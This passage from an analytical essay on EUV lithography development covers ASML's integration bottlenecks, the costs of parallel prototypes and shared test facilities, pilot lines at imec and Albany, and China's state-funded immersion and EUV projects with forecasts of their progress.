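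The NXE:3100 had a larger shortfall. In September 2009 Cymer's source produced 70 watts in bursts of 0.4 seconds, long enough to expose one field, and ASML estimated that the machine needed about twice that power to process 60 wafers an hour. Customers' machines ran at 10 watts in 2011. If exposure would have taken 60% of the machine's time at 60 wafers an hour, 10 watts would allow about seven wafers an hour.

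Keeping the power steady also involved both the source and the rest of the machine. Without feedback, the dose from Cymer's source varied by about 11% either way. In a test at 50 watts, feedback reduced that to 0.35%. ASML still had to connect this control to the sensors inside its own machine.

By 2014 the other subsystems were well ahead. The NXE:3300B could align its layers with those from immersion machines to within about 3.5 nanometres, but its throughput was 7% of the target. Putting more teams on the stages or the optics would not have helped much.

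### Seven prototypes, twelve machines

A toolmaker that pays for three light sources, two designs of optics and two designs of stage has seven subsystem prototypes. Any source can go with either set of optics and either stage, so there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 possible machines. Adding one more design of each part makes ten prototypes and 36 possible machines. The alpha tool at Albany cost $65 million, according to *EUV Tool Produces Images* (2007). Twelve machines at that price would cost $780 million, and each would need a crew that knew how to integrate it.

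No sensible company would build all twelve machines. It could choose the best source, optics and stage from separate tests and build only one machine, but it would miss faults that occur only in other combinations. It could also start with one complete machine and change one part at a time, which would mean testing five combinations if it had two other sources, one other set of optics and one other stage to try. Those five are enough only if the same source is best with any optics and stage. The most powerful source, for example, might dirty the mirrors faster in some machines and so perform worse there than a less powerful one.

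Fixed interfaces make that condition easier to meet. An interface specification states what one part must deliver to the next, such as a beam's position, size and angle, so that engineers can replace either part without redesigning the other. The test stand's optics and stages sat on kinematic mounts, which hold a part at just enough points to return it to the same position every time. Engineers could remove and reinstall these parts without repeating the alignment. They could also switch the machine between its two lasers.

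ASML similarly used the intermediate focus as a standard connection, so imec's NXE:3100 could run on the discharge source that Hendrickx, Hermans and colleagues describe in *EUV lithography in pre-production mode*. A company with three sources and one version of everything else can use such a connection to test the sources in turn on one machine instead of building three, if it accepts some waiting.

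But a fixed interface can waste performance. An EUV machine accepts light only from a limited range of positions and angles. Engineers express this limit as etendue, the area of the glowing plasma multiplied by the solid angle over which the collector gathers its light. Fomenkov and colleagues give a usual upper limit of between 1 and 3.3 square millimetre steradians, depending on the optics. If a developer increases power by enlarging the plasma, some of the extra light can't get into the rest of the machine.

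On the test stand, one type of xenon jet produced a glowing spot at least twice as large as another's, and the mirrors behind it could not use all the light. The developer of such a jet could meet a target for emitted watts and still miss the one for watts at the mask. A toolmaker could redesign the mirrors to accept a larger spot, but would lose the fixed interface that made the sources interchangeable.

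Physical barriers also reduce the amount of EUV light, because every material absorbs some of it. In the test stand, all the light had to pass through a thin membrane between the source chamber and the main chamber, which allowed engineers to control the gases in each separately.

### The limit set by integration

Suppose a programme takes ten years, with six years of subsystem work followed by four years of building, testing and correcting complete machines. If extra money halves the time for subsystem work, the programme takes 3 + 4 = 7 years. Even if the subsystems were ready on the first day, it would take four. In general, if money makes subsystem work s times faster,

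total time = 4 + (6 ÷ s) years

Computer engineers know the same limit as Amdahl's law: speeding up one part of a job cannot remove the time that the rest takes.

The cost of each year saved rises quickly. Suppose the subsystem work costs $1 billion at normal speed, and that working twice as fast costs twice as much, which is a gentler tradeoff than the average that Mansfield found:

| Speed of subsystem work | Cost of subsystem work | Total time (years) | Cost of each extra year saved |
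|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | $1 billion | 10 | – |
| Twice as fast | $2 billion | 7 | $0.3 billion |
| Four times as fast | $4 billion | 5.5 | $1.3 billion |
| Eight times as fast | $8 billion | 4.75 | $5.3 billion |

Rushing can also lengthen integration. If subsystems finished in three years have more hidden faults, and correcting them takes an extra year, the first doubling saves two years instead of three.

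In late 2009 ASML was building the top, middle and bottom of the NXE:3100 separately and checking individual functions, such as moving wafers and delivering the right light. It planned to leave throughput, imaging, overlay and reliability until it had a machine with all its functions working. ASML had aimed to ship pre-production machines in 2009, according to Benschop, Banine and colleagues, but that year it expected to ship in mid-2010. The first machine produced light at Samsung on Christmas Eve 2010. The next model was due in early 2012 and shipped in 2013.

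It is hard to say how much of the EUV programme was sequential. In 2001 ASML assigned a small team to build a prototype, which it shipped in 2006 (Hofman, 2022, *Making EUV*). Products followed 13 years later. If all 13 years had been integration, halving the time before 2006 would have cut the total only from 18 years to 15.5. That assumption is too pessimistic, because much of the later delay came from the source, which Cymer could partly improve on test stands. Chipmakers also needed time to learn how to use the machines. The example with six years and four is therefore an illustration, not an estimate for EUV.

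### Debugging several machines at once

The arithmetic assumes that integration has to happen on one machine after another. A company with enough money could build several complete machines and debug them at the same time. How much this would help depends on the kind of fault. If a fault occurs at random about once in 1,000 hours of operation, ten machines will typically produce it within 100 hours, and the engineers can then try several repairs at once. If a part wears out after 1,000 hours, the engineers will need 1,000 hours to discover this however many machines they run. Carbon, for example, took many months to build up on the test stand's mirrors.

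ASML shipped one alpha demo tool to imec in Belgium and another to Albany, so two complete machines were working at once. Albany's engineers produced their first images less than six months after delivery and full-field test chips in the spring of 2008. That year, Meiling, Boon and colleagues (2008) reported the first electrically working full-field device with a layer made by one of the alpha tools. Two sites could try more masks and resists than one, and an accident at one would not have stopped all the work.

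However, the two machines had the same design and the same main weakness, a low-power source. Semiconductor Digest's *ASML takes first EUV preproduction tool order* (2006) reports that both used xenon in October 2006. The tin discharge sources described earlier were installed later. ASML could not have learned from either machine, or from a third copy, what would happen at 100 watts. It shipped its next model four years after the alpha tools. The second machine may have saved some time, but there is no sign that it let ASML skip a generation of machines.

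ASML might have learned more by giving the two machines different sources, although it would have been harder to tell whether a fault came from the source. Nobody had a powerful source to install in 2006 anyway.

Companies also developed different complete machines in parallel. VerWey notes that in 2007 Nikon said it would ship its first two EUV machines to Intel and to Selete, a Japanese joint venture, and Canon was developing its own machine. As rivals, the companies had little reason to share what they learned about integration, and all but ASML had given up by 2011. Duplicating a machine also became much more expensive. Toolmakers had quoted $15 million to $20 million for an EUV machine in 2001, but ASML's pre-production model cost $120 million in 2010.

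ASML did save time by overlapping generations of machines. Its engineers were already planning the NXE:3300's new lens in 2009, before the NXE:3100 was complete. They could start early because they knew chipmakers would want finer features however the NXE:3100 performed, but they could not design corrections for faults they had not yet found.

### High-NA EUV as a test of reuse

ASML's newest EUV machines, known as high-NA, raise the numerical aperture from 0.33 to 0.55. They use the same wavelength as earlier EUV machines and draw on the tin source, vacuum methods and supply chain ASML had already developed. If much of the delay in the original programme came from making these things work together, high-NA should have gone from first machine to factory use much faster.

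ASML expected that. Hofman reports that in March 2022 it planned to ship the first machines at the end of 2023 and thought chipmakers would use them in volume in 2025. That would have been about two years from first shipment to volume use, compared with nine from the NXE:3100 to the first products. The first machine left for Intel on schedule in December 2023, but chipmakers had not started volume production with high-NA by the end of 2025. Some of that delay may have been commercial, because chipmakers could continue to use the older EUV machines and print a layer in two steps.

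Even with reuse, the new subsystems were slow to develop. ASML already had a lens design by 2018, more than five years before the first shipment. Hofman quotes Jos Benschop, who had started ASML's EUV programme, as saying the lens was so different that the engineers needed "a completely new way of manufacturing it" and measuring it. The stages also had to be faster and more accurate. But with a proven platform, the main delay is in work that separate teams can share, so extra money should save more time than it did for the first EUV machines.

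The new machines keep the standard mask size, as mask makers wanted. This let mask makers keep much of their equipment, but the machines have to make about twice as many exposures. To fit the wider range of angles without a larger mask, the optics shrink the pattern by a factor of four in one direction and eight in the other, so one mask covers only half the usual area of the wafer. The extra exposures are one reason the machines need faster stages.

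ASML could build several high-NA machines at once with some confidence, because it had already found and corrected many of the faults in the parts they share with older models. A company that has never completed an EUV machine has no earlier model to build on. If it builds three copies of its first design, all three may stop at the same fault, and the engineers will still have to correct it before they can find the next.

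## Shared pilot lines and test facilities

Paying for more prototypes saves time only if engineers can test them, and few places have the equipment to test EUV technology. Engineers can check most parts of a machine before it is complete, but each kind of test needs a different facility:

| What engineers test | Equipment | Who runs it | How many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirrors and detectors | EUV beamlines, which carry light from a storage ring, and reflectometers | National laboratories and universities | A handful of sites |
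| Resist | Small-field exposure tools, plus equipment to coat, develop and measure wafers | Research centres such as Lawrence Berkeley | A handful of sites |
| Mask blanks (masks without a pattern) | Inspection machines | Makers of blanks and masks | Two main suppliers of the machines |
| Complete process | Pilot line with a high-NA machine | Imec in Belgium, NY Creates in Albany | Two public sites |

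One of the beamline sites belongs to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose storage ring, SURF III, has four beamlines for EUV work, according to *Report from the Extreme Ultraviolet (EUV) Lithography Working Group Meeting* (Rasmussen, Wilthan and Simonds, 2023). Two measure optical properties, one tests how long mirror coatings last, and one is used for both resist and mirror damage.

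The exposure tool at Lawrence Berkeley, which SEMATECH supported, also takes its light from a storage ring. It prints a field of 0.2 by 0.6 millimetres, about one seven-thousandth of the area that a standard EUV machine prints at once. That is enough to show whether a resist can hold fine lines. *Next Generation Lithography* (2011), a white paper that staff at Cymer, Lawrence Berkeley and SEMATECH wrote for NIST, explains that chemists could improve resists without waiting for a powerful plasma source, so work on the resists and the source could overlap. But no toolmaker would develop such a machine by itself, because the market for lithography tools used only in resist research is too small.

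Masks had a similar problem. SEMATECH ran centres for mask blanks and resists at Albany, and the industry had ranked defect-free masks among its three hardest problems since 2003. In 2011 engineers were finding defects 30 nanometres across but needed to find defects of 16 nanometres. Inspection without EUV light cannot reliably show defects buried in an EUV mask's mirror layers, but many had assumed it would be enough. By the time they accepted that they needed EUV light, the inspection equipment was far behind the lithography machines. The white paper called this equipment "far too costly for any single company", though it was asking for public money. SEMATECH then organised chipmakers to share the cost of a mask microscope from Zeiss. VerWey now lists two suppliers of equipment for inspecting mask blanks, KLA and Lasertec.

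### Imec and Albany

A pilot line surrounds the lithography machine with the equipment for the steps before and after it. Imec, a research centre in Leuven with over 6,500 employees, hosts a European pilot line called NanoIC. NY Creates, a non-profit organisation, runs the Albany complex. Both received a high-NA machine in 2026:

| | Imec | Albany |
|---|---|---|
| Project announced | May 2024 | December 2023 |
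| High-NA machine arrives | March 2026 | In parts, from July 2026 |
| First use | Full qualification expected by the end of 2026 | First wafers in November 2026 |
| New cleanroom | 2,000 m², with 4,000 m² to follow | About 4,600 m² |
| Announced investment | €2.5 billion | $10 billion |

The dates and floor area for imec come mainly from *imec opens NanoIC pilot line to drive innovation in sub-2 nm SoC* (2026) and *Imec receives the world’s most advanced High NA EUV system* (2026). Those for Albany come from *Albany chip research center opens after its first wafer runs* (2026), Hess's *Albany NanoTech Complex acquires ASML High NA EUV tools for chip research* (2026), and NY Creates' *EUV Lithography Center*.

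The two totals are hard to compare. At imec, the EU pays €700 million, national and regional governments pay another €700 million, and ASML and other companies pay the rest, according to the European Commission's *EU invests €700 million in newly opened NanoIC* (2026). New York State contributes $1 billion, and its industrial partners have promised $9 billion. TrendForce reports that the machine costs roughly $400 million, so most of the money is spent on other things. Under a 2023 agreement, ASML also planned to supply imec with an immersion machine, a standard EUV machine and two kinds of measuring equipment.

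Companies get access mainly by joining a research programme. Imec's partners include chipmakers, equipment and resist suppliers, start-ups and universities. They pay to take part and send engineers to work alongside imec's own in Leuven. Albany's partners include IBM, Micron, Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron and ASML. The state expected to finish qualifying the new machine within days of the opening on 30 November, after which partners could begin their own tests.

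These arrangements suit a company with a new resist, mask or measuring instrument. They may suit a rival toolmaker less well, because ASML is a partner at both sites and helps to fund NanoIC. A start-up with a competing lithography machine would need floor space, a resist coater and measuring equipment, and it might not want ASML's engineers nearby. xLight, which is installing its prototype light source at Albany, partly avoids this problem because it hopes to supply light to ASML's machines, not replace them.

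### How many variants a facility can test

Suppose a facility has 6,000 usable hours a year, after maintenance and breakdowns, and each variant of a subsystem needs 500 hours of testing. The facility can test 6,000 ÷ 500 = 12 variants a year. A company that pays for 24 variants needs two years to test them all, even if it builds them all in a week.

The team may not need to test every variant in full. If exactly one of the 24 variants works, the team will find it after 12.5 tests on average, or about a year. It could also give each variant a 50-hour trial and then test only the best six in full. That takes 1,200 + 3,000 = 4,200 hours, a little over eight months. But a short trial could eliminate the right variant, such as one that starts slowly but keeps its mirrors clean for longer.

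A single test facility also weakens the case for building all the variants at the start. The variants have to be tested one at a time, so the team can learn from the early tests before it builds the later variants. If a variant takes six months to build and one month to test, the team can wait for the results of 17 tests before it starts building the last of the 24, and still have it ready in time for its test. Building all 24 at once would not finish the testing any sooner, and the later designs could not use the earlier results. The company should therefore build only as many at a time as it needs to keep the facility busy.

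### Why waiting times grow

Several companies usually share a facility, and their prototypes arrive at irregular times. A standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait before a test begins:

average wait = test time × u ÷ (1 − u)

Here u is the fraction of the facility's usable time that is already taken. The formula assumes that prototypes arrive at random and that some tests take much longer than others. A 500-hour test takes one month of the facility's time, which gives these waits:

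| Share of time in use | Variants tested a year | Average wait (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 1 |
| 80% | 9.6 | 4 |
| 90% | 10.8 | 9 |
| 95% | 11.4 | 19 |

Raising use from 90% to 95% adds 0.6 variants a year but lengthens the wait by ten months. A busy facility has few idle hours to catch up after a long test or a sudden rush, so delays accumulate. If every test took exactly 500 hours, the waits would be half as long but would grow in the same way as use rises.

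Adding a second identical facility can cut the average wait from nine months to about eight days if 10.8 variants a year share the two facilities and each goes to whichever is free first. Each facility is then in use only 45% of the time, which a finance director may see as waste.

The cost of that idle time can be estimated roughly. A $400 million machine that lasts ten years costs $40 million a year, or $3.7 million for each of the 10.8 variants, and two machines cost $7.4 million per variant. The extra $3.7 million saves almost nine months of waiting, at a little over $400,000 a month. Buildings, staff and the surrounding equipment could make the actual cost several times higher, but it would still be far below the $29 million it cost to save a month in the earlier example of a $1 billion programme at Mansfield's average elasticity.

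### Whether money can duplicate the facility

Albany took almost three years to get from the announcement to the first wafers, and builders will not finish the new building until early 2027. Yet the site already had working EUV equipment and about 3,000 people from industry, government and universities, according to NY Creates' *Q1 Update 2026 Annual Review* (2026), which puts the site's assets and operations at $25 billion over more than 20 years. A new site would have to find people with similar experience, probably by hiring them from imec, Albany or the chipmakers.

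The machines are also scarce. Fewer than a dozen of imec's model existed in March 2026, according to a Reuters count cited by TrendForce. *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output* (James, 2026) reports that ASML's annual report for 2025 gave Zeiss's capacity as the limit on ASML's output of lithography machines. Zeiss is expanding its Oberkochen site, but the first new building there opened four years after construction began. A sponsor who offers to pay double for a machine may get one sooner, but mostly by taking another customer's place.

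Existing chip factories are the main alternative to shared pilot lines. Killian (2026), in *Intel Foundry And ASML Pass 1 Million Wafers On High-NA EUV Lithography*, reports that Intel and ASML had put a million wafers through high-NA machines in research and early production by September 2026. A research centre with one machine running at 100 wafers an hour for 6,000 hours a year would need 20 months to print as many. Factories therefore find rare faults and worn parts much sooner than a pilot line can.

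But testing in a factory takes time away from production. A 500-hour test on a machine that prints 220 wafers an hour displaces up to 110,000 exposures. The owner also risks contamination from an unproven part and the exposure of its processes to outsiders. A chipmaker may accept this disruption and risk to improve a machine it already owns, as Intel has, but it has less reason to do so for a start-up's first prototype. Factories are therefore most useful late in development, when the remaining faults are rare and the design is nearly settled.

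### What rival teams gain from shared tests

A sponsor who pays for several branches needs to know which is best, but the ranking can be wrong if each team tests with its own equipment. If one team's detector reads 10% too high and another's reads 10% too low, the first team's 200-watt source will measure 220 watts and the second team's 230-watt source will measure 207, so the sponsor will choose the weaker one. If both teams use the same detector, the error changes both readings by the same percentage and the ranking is correct.

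The power of an EUV source is difficult to measure. Rasmussen and colleagues explain that engineers estimate it indirectly, by filming a material that glows when EUV light strikes it. NIST could calibrate EUV detectors only at powers of milliwatts, far below the output of a production source. A shared measuring station would have made the competing claims for discharge and laser-plasma sources easier to judge, though its measurements would not have shown which type could improve more.

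Teams at a shared site can also warn each other of problems, such as a new resist that dirties the mirrors. Sharing facilities shortens waits too. By the formula above, two companies that each keep their own facility 90% full wait nine months for a test. If they pool the two facilities, they wait a little over four months.

Secrecy limits these benefits. Companies at NIST's 2023 meeting would not discuss important details without non-disclosure agreements, which are complicated for federal employees to sign. The participants recommended that NIST complete these agreements within two months of a project's start. An agreement that took two months would still take more than twice as long as a 500-hour test.

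Sharing a facility also means that if its only machine breaks down, every branch that depends on it stops. Imec reduced this risk during its move by keeping its joint laboratory with ASML in Veldhoven open until the machine in Leuven was ready.

### The gaps that NIST identified in 2023

NIST held its meeting in April 2023 to find out what EUV developers needed from it. Most of the gaps they named were in measurement:

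| Subject | What developers lacked | What NIST already had |
|---|---|---|
| Molten tin | Reliable data on its properties at high pressure | A database of metals, and an unfinished instrument to measure the speed of sound in them |
| Laser and EUV light | Calibration at the power used in production | EUV calibration at milliwatts |
| Plasma | Simulations accurate enough to predict results | Workshops to compare simulation programs, without direct funding |
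| Resist | Chemical analysis of random defects, and fast ways to check billions of features | Experimental instruments using EUV light |
| Collector mirrors | Understanding of where the tin goes and how to remove it | Maps of a mirror's reflectivity |

Missing data on tin slowed the development of droplet generators. Designers had no reliable figures for tin at the pressures they used, so they extrapolated from published data and then adjusted the whole system by trial and error. Better data would let them reject some designs before building them, which would also free time on the test machines. Rasmussen and colleagues report that experiments were still more valuable than theory or simulation in all five subjects.

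One stated purpose of the meeting was to prevent NIST's scientists from seeking money for parallel programmes. That makes sense for a database of tin properties, since a second one would add little, but less so for a new instrument that may not work, where a second approach could be worth its cost.

Public money has since gone mainly into large facilities. The US CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $11 billion for research and led to the National Semiconductor Technology Center (NSTC). Natcast, the non-profit set up to run the NSTC, opened the EUV Accelerator at Albany in July 2025 as one of three planned national facilities, with access for NSTC members. By December 2025, NIST had taken over leadership of the NSTC and chosen xLight for its first award. The federal government has also agreed to put up to $1 billion into a quantum-chip factory at Albany, according to the Office of Senator Chuck Schumer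 (*Schumer Celebrates Arrival of Cutting-Edge Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography (EUV) Chip-Making Technology Components*), but the factory will not add lithography test time.

NanoIC is the largest of the pilot lines funded under the EU Chips Act. It opened in February 2026 and plans to add more than a hundred tools over five years, at imec and at partner sites in France, Germany, Finland, Romania and Ireland. The sites will give developers more places to test individual process steps, but developers who need high-NA exposures on a public pilot line in Europe will all depend on the one machine in Leuven.

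## China's state-funded lithography projects

Export controls have prevented ASML from selling any EUV machines to customers in China and restrict sales of its more advanced immersion machines. The Chinese government is therefore paying for domestic versions of both. Several organisations are working on each kind at the same time, though some that look like rivals are building different parts of the same machine.

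The cost of the effort is unclear. The third phase of the Big Fund, the state's main investment fund for chips, has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), according to *Innovation under Pressure* (2026), an analysis in the journal American Affairs. But that money is for the whole chip industry, and officials have been slow to pay it out. We therefore can't calculate a price for each month saved, which we could do for Nelson's aircraft.

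Most of the technical detail comes from journalists' unnamed sources, and official announcements are not much more reliable. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, explains that Chinese local governments, universities and companies have strong reasons to exaggerate their progress, because announcing it wins them recognition and funding. Richard Yu, who chairs Huawei's consumer business, confirmed in October 2026 that China is developing EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026), but his confirmation does not show how well the work is going.

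### Three companies, perhaps one immersion machine

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) started in 2002 as part of a national research programme. It built a prototype machine for making 90-nanometre chips in 2011 but has sold very few such machines, and most of its customers use its equipment to package finished chips. This history comes from *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, a June 2026 study by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

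SMEE has also developed an immersion machine for 28-nanometre chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, SMEE announced it in 2023 but no chipmaker has deployed it. SMEE said at a 2026 trade fair that customers were in the final stage of validating it, according to a post on a Chinese finance site cited in TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China’s DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026). A government contract from December 2025, worth about 110 million yuan ($16 million), is firmer evidence of what SMEE can deliver, and it was for a machine with a resolution of only 110 nanometres.

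Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai company founded in 2022, seems to have moved faster. SiCarrier, an equipment maker controlled by the Shenzhen city government, owns half of it. Journalists and analysts link SiCarrier closely to Huawei, which denies any affiliation. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, was testing Yuliangsheng's 28-nanometre immersion machine, and compared the machine to one that ASML introduced in 2008.

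The third company is Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. Reuters identified it in July 2026 as the leader of China's immersion production, in a report The Straits Times published as *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). Corporate records show that Aishengna dates from August 2023, has 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) in registered capital, belongs to two state-owned shareholders and shares an address with Yuliangsheng. Reuters had only one unnamed source for the more important claim, that Aishengna has taken in teams from both Yuliangsheng and SMEE.

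If that is true, the three companies may now be making a single design. But in September the Financial Times still described Yuliangsheng as a separate maker that was developing several prototypes with SMEE's support.

Reports of output also differ. The Information, a technology news site, reported on 27 July that production had begun, with about five machines planned for 2026 and roughly 20 for 2027. Three days later, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that the first five had already been delivered. The Financial Times then reported that Yuliangsheng would produce 12 by the end of the year. The figures could all be right if output rose faster than planned, or if the higher number includes prototypes that Aishengna does not count. None of the companies has confirmed any of these figures.

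ASML supplies about 130 immersion machines a year, so five machines would equal 4% of its output and 12 would equal 9%. The Chinese machines are probably slower as well, though their makers have published no figures for throughput or overlay.

Imported parts are the main limit on production. According to Tom's Hardware, many critical components still come from Japan, and supplier delays limited the 2026 plan to about five machines. The Financial Times reported that Yuliangsheng's machines use projection lenses from Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. Industry sources suggested that the lenses may be second-hand. A second-hand lens can get a prototype working, but Yuliangsheng is unlikely to find 20 of them a year.

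### One EUV prototype and several light sources

The main account of China's EUV work is Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025). According to its sources, a team of former ASML engineers completed a prototype in a high-security Shenzhen laboratory in early 2025. The machine fills nearly an entire factory floor and produces EUV light, but it had not made a working chip by December 2025. The government runs the project, and Huawei coordinates the companies and research institutes involved.

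Other teams are developing light sources:

| Project | Backer | Reported result | Date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen prototype | Central government, with Huawei | Produces EUV light, no chips | Early 2025 | Unnamed sources |
| Lin Nan's solid-state laser source | Chinese Academy of Sciences | 3.42% of laser energy becomes usable EUV light | March 2025 | Published paper |
| Harbin's discharge source (LDP) | Harbin Institute of Technology | About 100 watts | 2025 | Chinese media |
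| Langdao Silex's plasma source | Shanghai start-up, investors unclear | 15 watts | October 2026 | Company announcement |
| Tsinghua's accelerator source | Tsinghua University | No reported output | – | Academic proposal |

*Innovation under Pressure* considers it highly likely that the Shenzhen team has produced some EUV light, but adds that people in the industry have seen no independent proof. Reuters' sources said that the team had salvaged parts from older ASML machines. The paper argues that these were probably DUV machines, since China has no EUV machines to take apart. Engineers could reuse the equipment that moves wafers, for example, but not the lenses.

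Lin Nan worked at ASML from 2015 to 2021, then moved to an institute in Shanghai. According to Asia Times, his team fires a solid-state laser at tin, while ASML uses a carbon dioxide laser. Commercial sources need an efficiency of about 5.5%, and Lin's team believes its method could in theory reach 6%. The laser's largest pulses carried 600 millijoules. To fire such pulses 50,000 times a second, as often as ASML's 2017 source, the team would also need a laser with an average power of 30 kilowatts. Asia Times found no public evidence that Lin works on the Shenzhen machine.

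Harbin's source is listed at 100 watts, compared with about 600 for ASML's production sources, but it is unclear whether Harbin's figure is for power at intermediate focus, where the light enters the scanner. Power at the plasma can be much higher than at intermediate focus, as it was for XTREME's discharge source. Some analysts also doubt that Harbin's method can reach much more than 100 watts.

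Langdao Silex claims that 90% of the components in its 15-watt EUV light source are Chinese. Li (2026) reports in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* that the source is still three to five years from mass production. If all 15 watts reached an ASML machine whose resist needed 160 watts for 100 wafers an hour, exposing each wafer would take almost four minutes, and the machine would print about 15 wafers an hour. Cymer's source delivered 10 watts in customers' machines in 2011, so Langdao would be at roughly that stage if its source can run as steadily.

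Scientists at Tsinghua University want to produce EUV light from electrons circulating in a ring 100 to 150 metres around. The AI Futures Project mentions reports that the scientists have received funding for a test site in Xiongan, a new city near Beijing.

### Parallel branches, shared work and duplication

The light-source projects are true parallel efforts, because a lithography machine needs only one light source. *Innovation under Pressure* also describes work on an ASML-style source and on one that fires many fibre lasers at tin. Several of these sources use tin and so share the problem of keeping it off the mirrors. Tsinghua's ring avoids that problem but is the furthest from producing useful light.

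Most of the other institutions are dividing up the work on one machine. The Changchun Institute of Optics, Fine Mechanics and Physics, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, works on the optics of the Shenzhen prototype. Huawei's investment arm has put money into Fujian Zhiqi Photonics, which makes precision optics for immersion machines, and Beijing RSLaser, which makes light sources for them.

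Counting these institutions as separate attempts would overstate the programme's chance of success. If three teams each have an 80% chance of developing the same part, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99%. If they are developing three different parts and the machine needs them all, the chance that all three succeed is only 51%.

SMEE's and Yuliangsheng's immersion machines are the clearest case of duplication, since both are meant for 28-nanometre chips and use the same basic method. A second team provides some insurance against bad management or poor workmanship, but it adds little information about which method works, because ASML has already shown that this one does.

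Harbin's source is harder to classify. Chinese media reported in March 2025 that Huawei was testing an EUV machine in Dongguan, near Shenzhen, with a source from Harbin and optics from Changchun, and with SMEE managing integration. If so, Harbin supplies one machine as well as competing with the other light sources. Nobody has publicly established whether the Dongguan machine exists, or whether it is the same as the one in Shenzhen.

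Politics explains some of the overlap. *Innovation under Pressure* describes two competing groups in the chip industry, one around Huawei and the other around SMIC and the established toolmakers. The state's main planning agency supports Huawei's group, while the industry ministry, which oversees the Big Fund, worries that Huawei has too much influence. Huawei's group includes about thirty organisations working on advanced lithography. An engineer choosing branches for their technical differences might not choose the ones this rivalry produces.

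Secrecy also makes parallel work less useful. One of Reuters' sources said Huawei isolates its teams and that they don't know what the others are doing. If so, the teams can't warn each other about faults, and few people can see when two partial successes could be combined. Secrecy caused a similar problem in the Manhattan Project.

### The call for a Chinese ASML

In March 2026 a co-founder of SMIC and the heads of the memory maker YMTC, the equipment maker Naura and the design-software company Empyrean were among several industry leaders who criticised this arrangement in a Chinese science journal. They called the country's chip industry "small, fragmented, and weak", as translated in Tom's Hardware's *China's top chip execs claim ASML alternative 'small, fragmented, and weak'*. They counted more than 180 companies making equipment for chip factories, according to TrendForce.

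According to Pan and Chen's Reuters coverage of the article, the executives wrote that different Chinese institutions had made breakthroughs in EUV light sources, wafer stages and optics, but that nobody had integrated these into a complete lithography machine. They wanted the government to pool money and staff under a single integrator, the role ASML plays for its suppliers, and to set up shared facilities for testing new equipment. heise's *Lithography systems* adds that they recommended mergers.

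The executives are well placed to judge, but they have an interest in the outcome, because large companies usually gain when a government merges small ones. Naura has begun to develop lithography machines, adding another team to a field that its chairman considers too crowded.

Four months later, Reuters reported that Aishengna had brought together teams from SMEE and Yuliangsheng. Tom's Hardware sees this as the first result of the pressure to consolidate. That is plausible, but Aishengna was founded more than two years before the executives' article, and no report gives the date of the teams' move, so the merger may have started before they wrote it.

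Huawei has taken on some of the coordinating role that the executives wanted. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes an analyst at the research firm Bernstein who describes Huawei as the project manager of China's DUV effort. Huawei invests in suppliers, persuades chipmakers to try machines unproven in production, and can test the machines on its own lines.

Merging the two immersion teams makes sense if they were following the same design. Experts in lenses and stages are scarce, and one team can use them better than two. The merged company can also send copies of one machine to several factories, which should reveal rare faults sooner than using a single machine would. The Information named SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT as early customers.

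The argument for merging the EUV light-source projects is weaker, because the sources work in different ways and no Chinese team has yet shown that its source can run a production machine. The AI Futures Project sees a similar tradeoff in Chinese policy: competing projects protect against the failure of any one of them, but if the government spreads its resources too thinly, none will have enough for the long period of testing with chipmakers.

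### What the immersion machines change in the forecasts

The AI Futures Project forecast when Chinese lithography machines would enter large-scale commercial use, covering both immersion machines that can make 7-nanometre chips and EUV machines that can make 5-nanometre chips. It started by assuming that China would need as long as ASML and its customers did, and measured that time in two ways. The first compared the whole history of each industry. The second matched China's best machine to an old ASML machine and counted the years ASML and its customers took from there.

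| Machine | Starting point in China | Years needed elsewhere | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion | SMEE's founding, 2002 | 30 (1988 to 2018) | 2032 |
| Immersion | SMEE's first basic DUV machine, 2011 | 27 (1991 to 2018) | 2038 |
| Immersion | Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | 8 (2007 to 2015) | 2033 |
| Immersion | Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | 11 (2007 to 2018) | 2036 |
| EUV | National industrial plan, 2015 | 23 (1997 to 2020) | 2038 |
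| EUV | Serious commercial effort, 2021 | 23 (1997 to 2020) | 2044 |
| EUV | Shenzhen prototype, 2025 | 12 (2008 to 2020) | 2037 |
| EUV | Shenzhen prototype, 2025 | 14 (2006 to 2020) | 2039 |

From these results, the group suggests the mid-2030s for immersion lithography and the late 2030s for EUV. It treats these dates as baselines to adjust, because each is based on essentially one company's history.

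News of the immersion machines, which broke a month later, did not contradict the forecast, although some headlines suggested it had, such as ChinaTechNews' *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). The forecast was about large-scale commercial production at 7 nanometres, and chipmakers are still validating the five machines for 28-nanometre chips. The forecast also took into account Yuliangsheng's prototype and its reported aim of mass production in 2027.

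The news does move one step earlier. The AI Futures Project expected Yuliangsheng's 2027 machine to be similar to a model that ASML first shipped in 2009. After 2009, ASML took six years to produce a machine suitable for 7-nanometre chips, and TSMC took nine to make such chips commercially. If the 2026 machines are already as good as the 2009 model, the same intervals give 2032 to 2035, one year earlier than the original range.

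Chinese toolmakers' lack of factory experience is also becoming a weaker reason to expect slow progress. In 2023 a Chinese semiconductor executive told the Financial Times that no chipmaker had ever dared to use a domestic lithography machine in its factory. Now SMIC is testing one, and at least two other chipmakers expect deliveries. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese chipmakers must buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from domestic suppliers. The machines will therefore have customers even if they are worse than ASML's, and their makers will get the factory experience they need to improve them.

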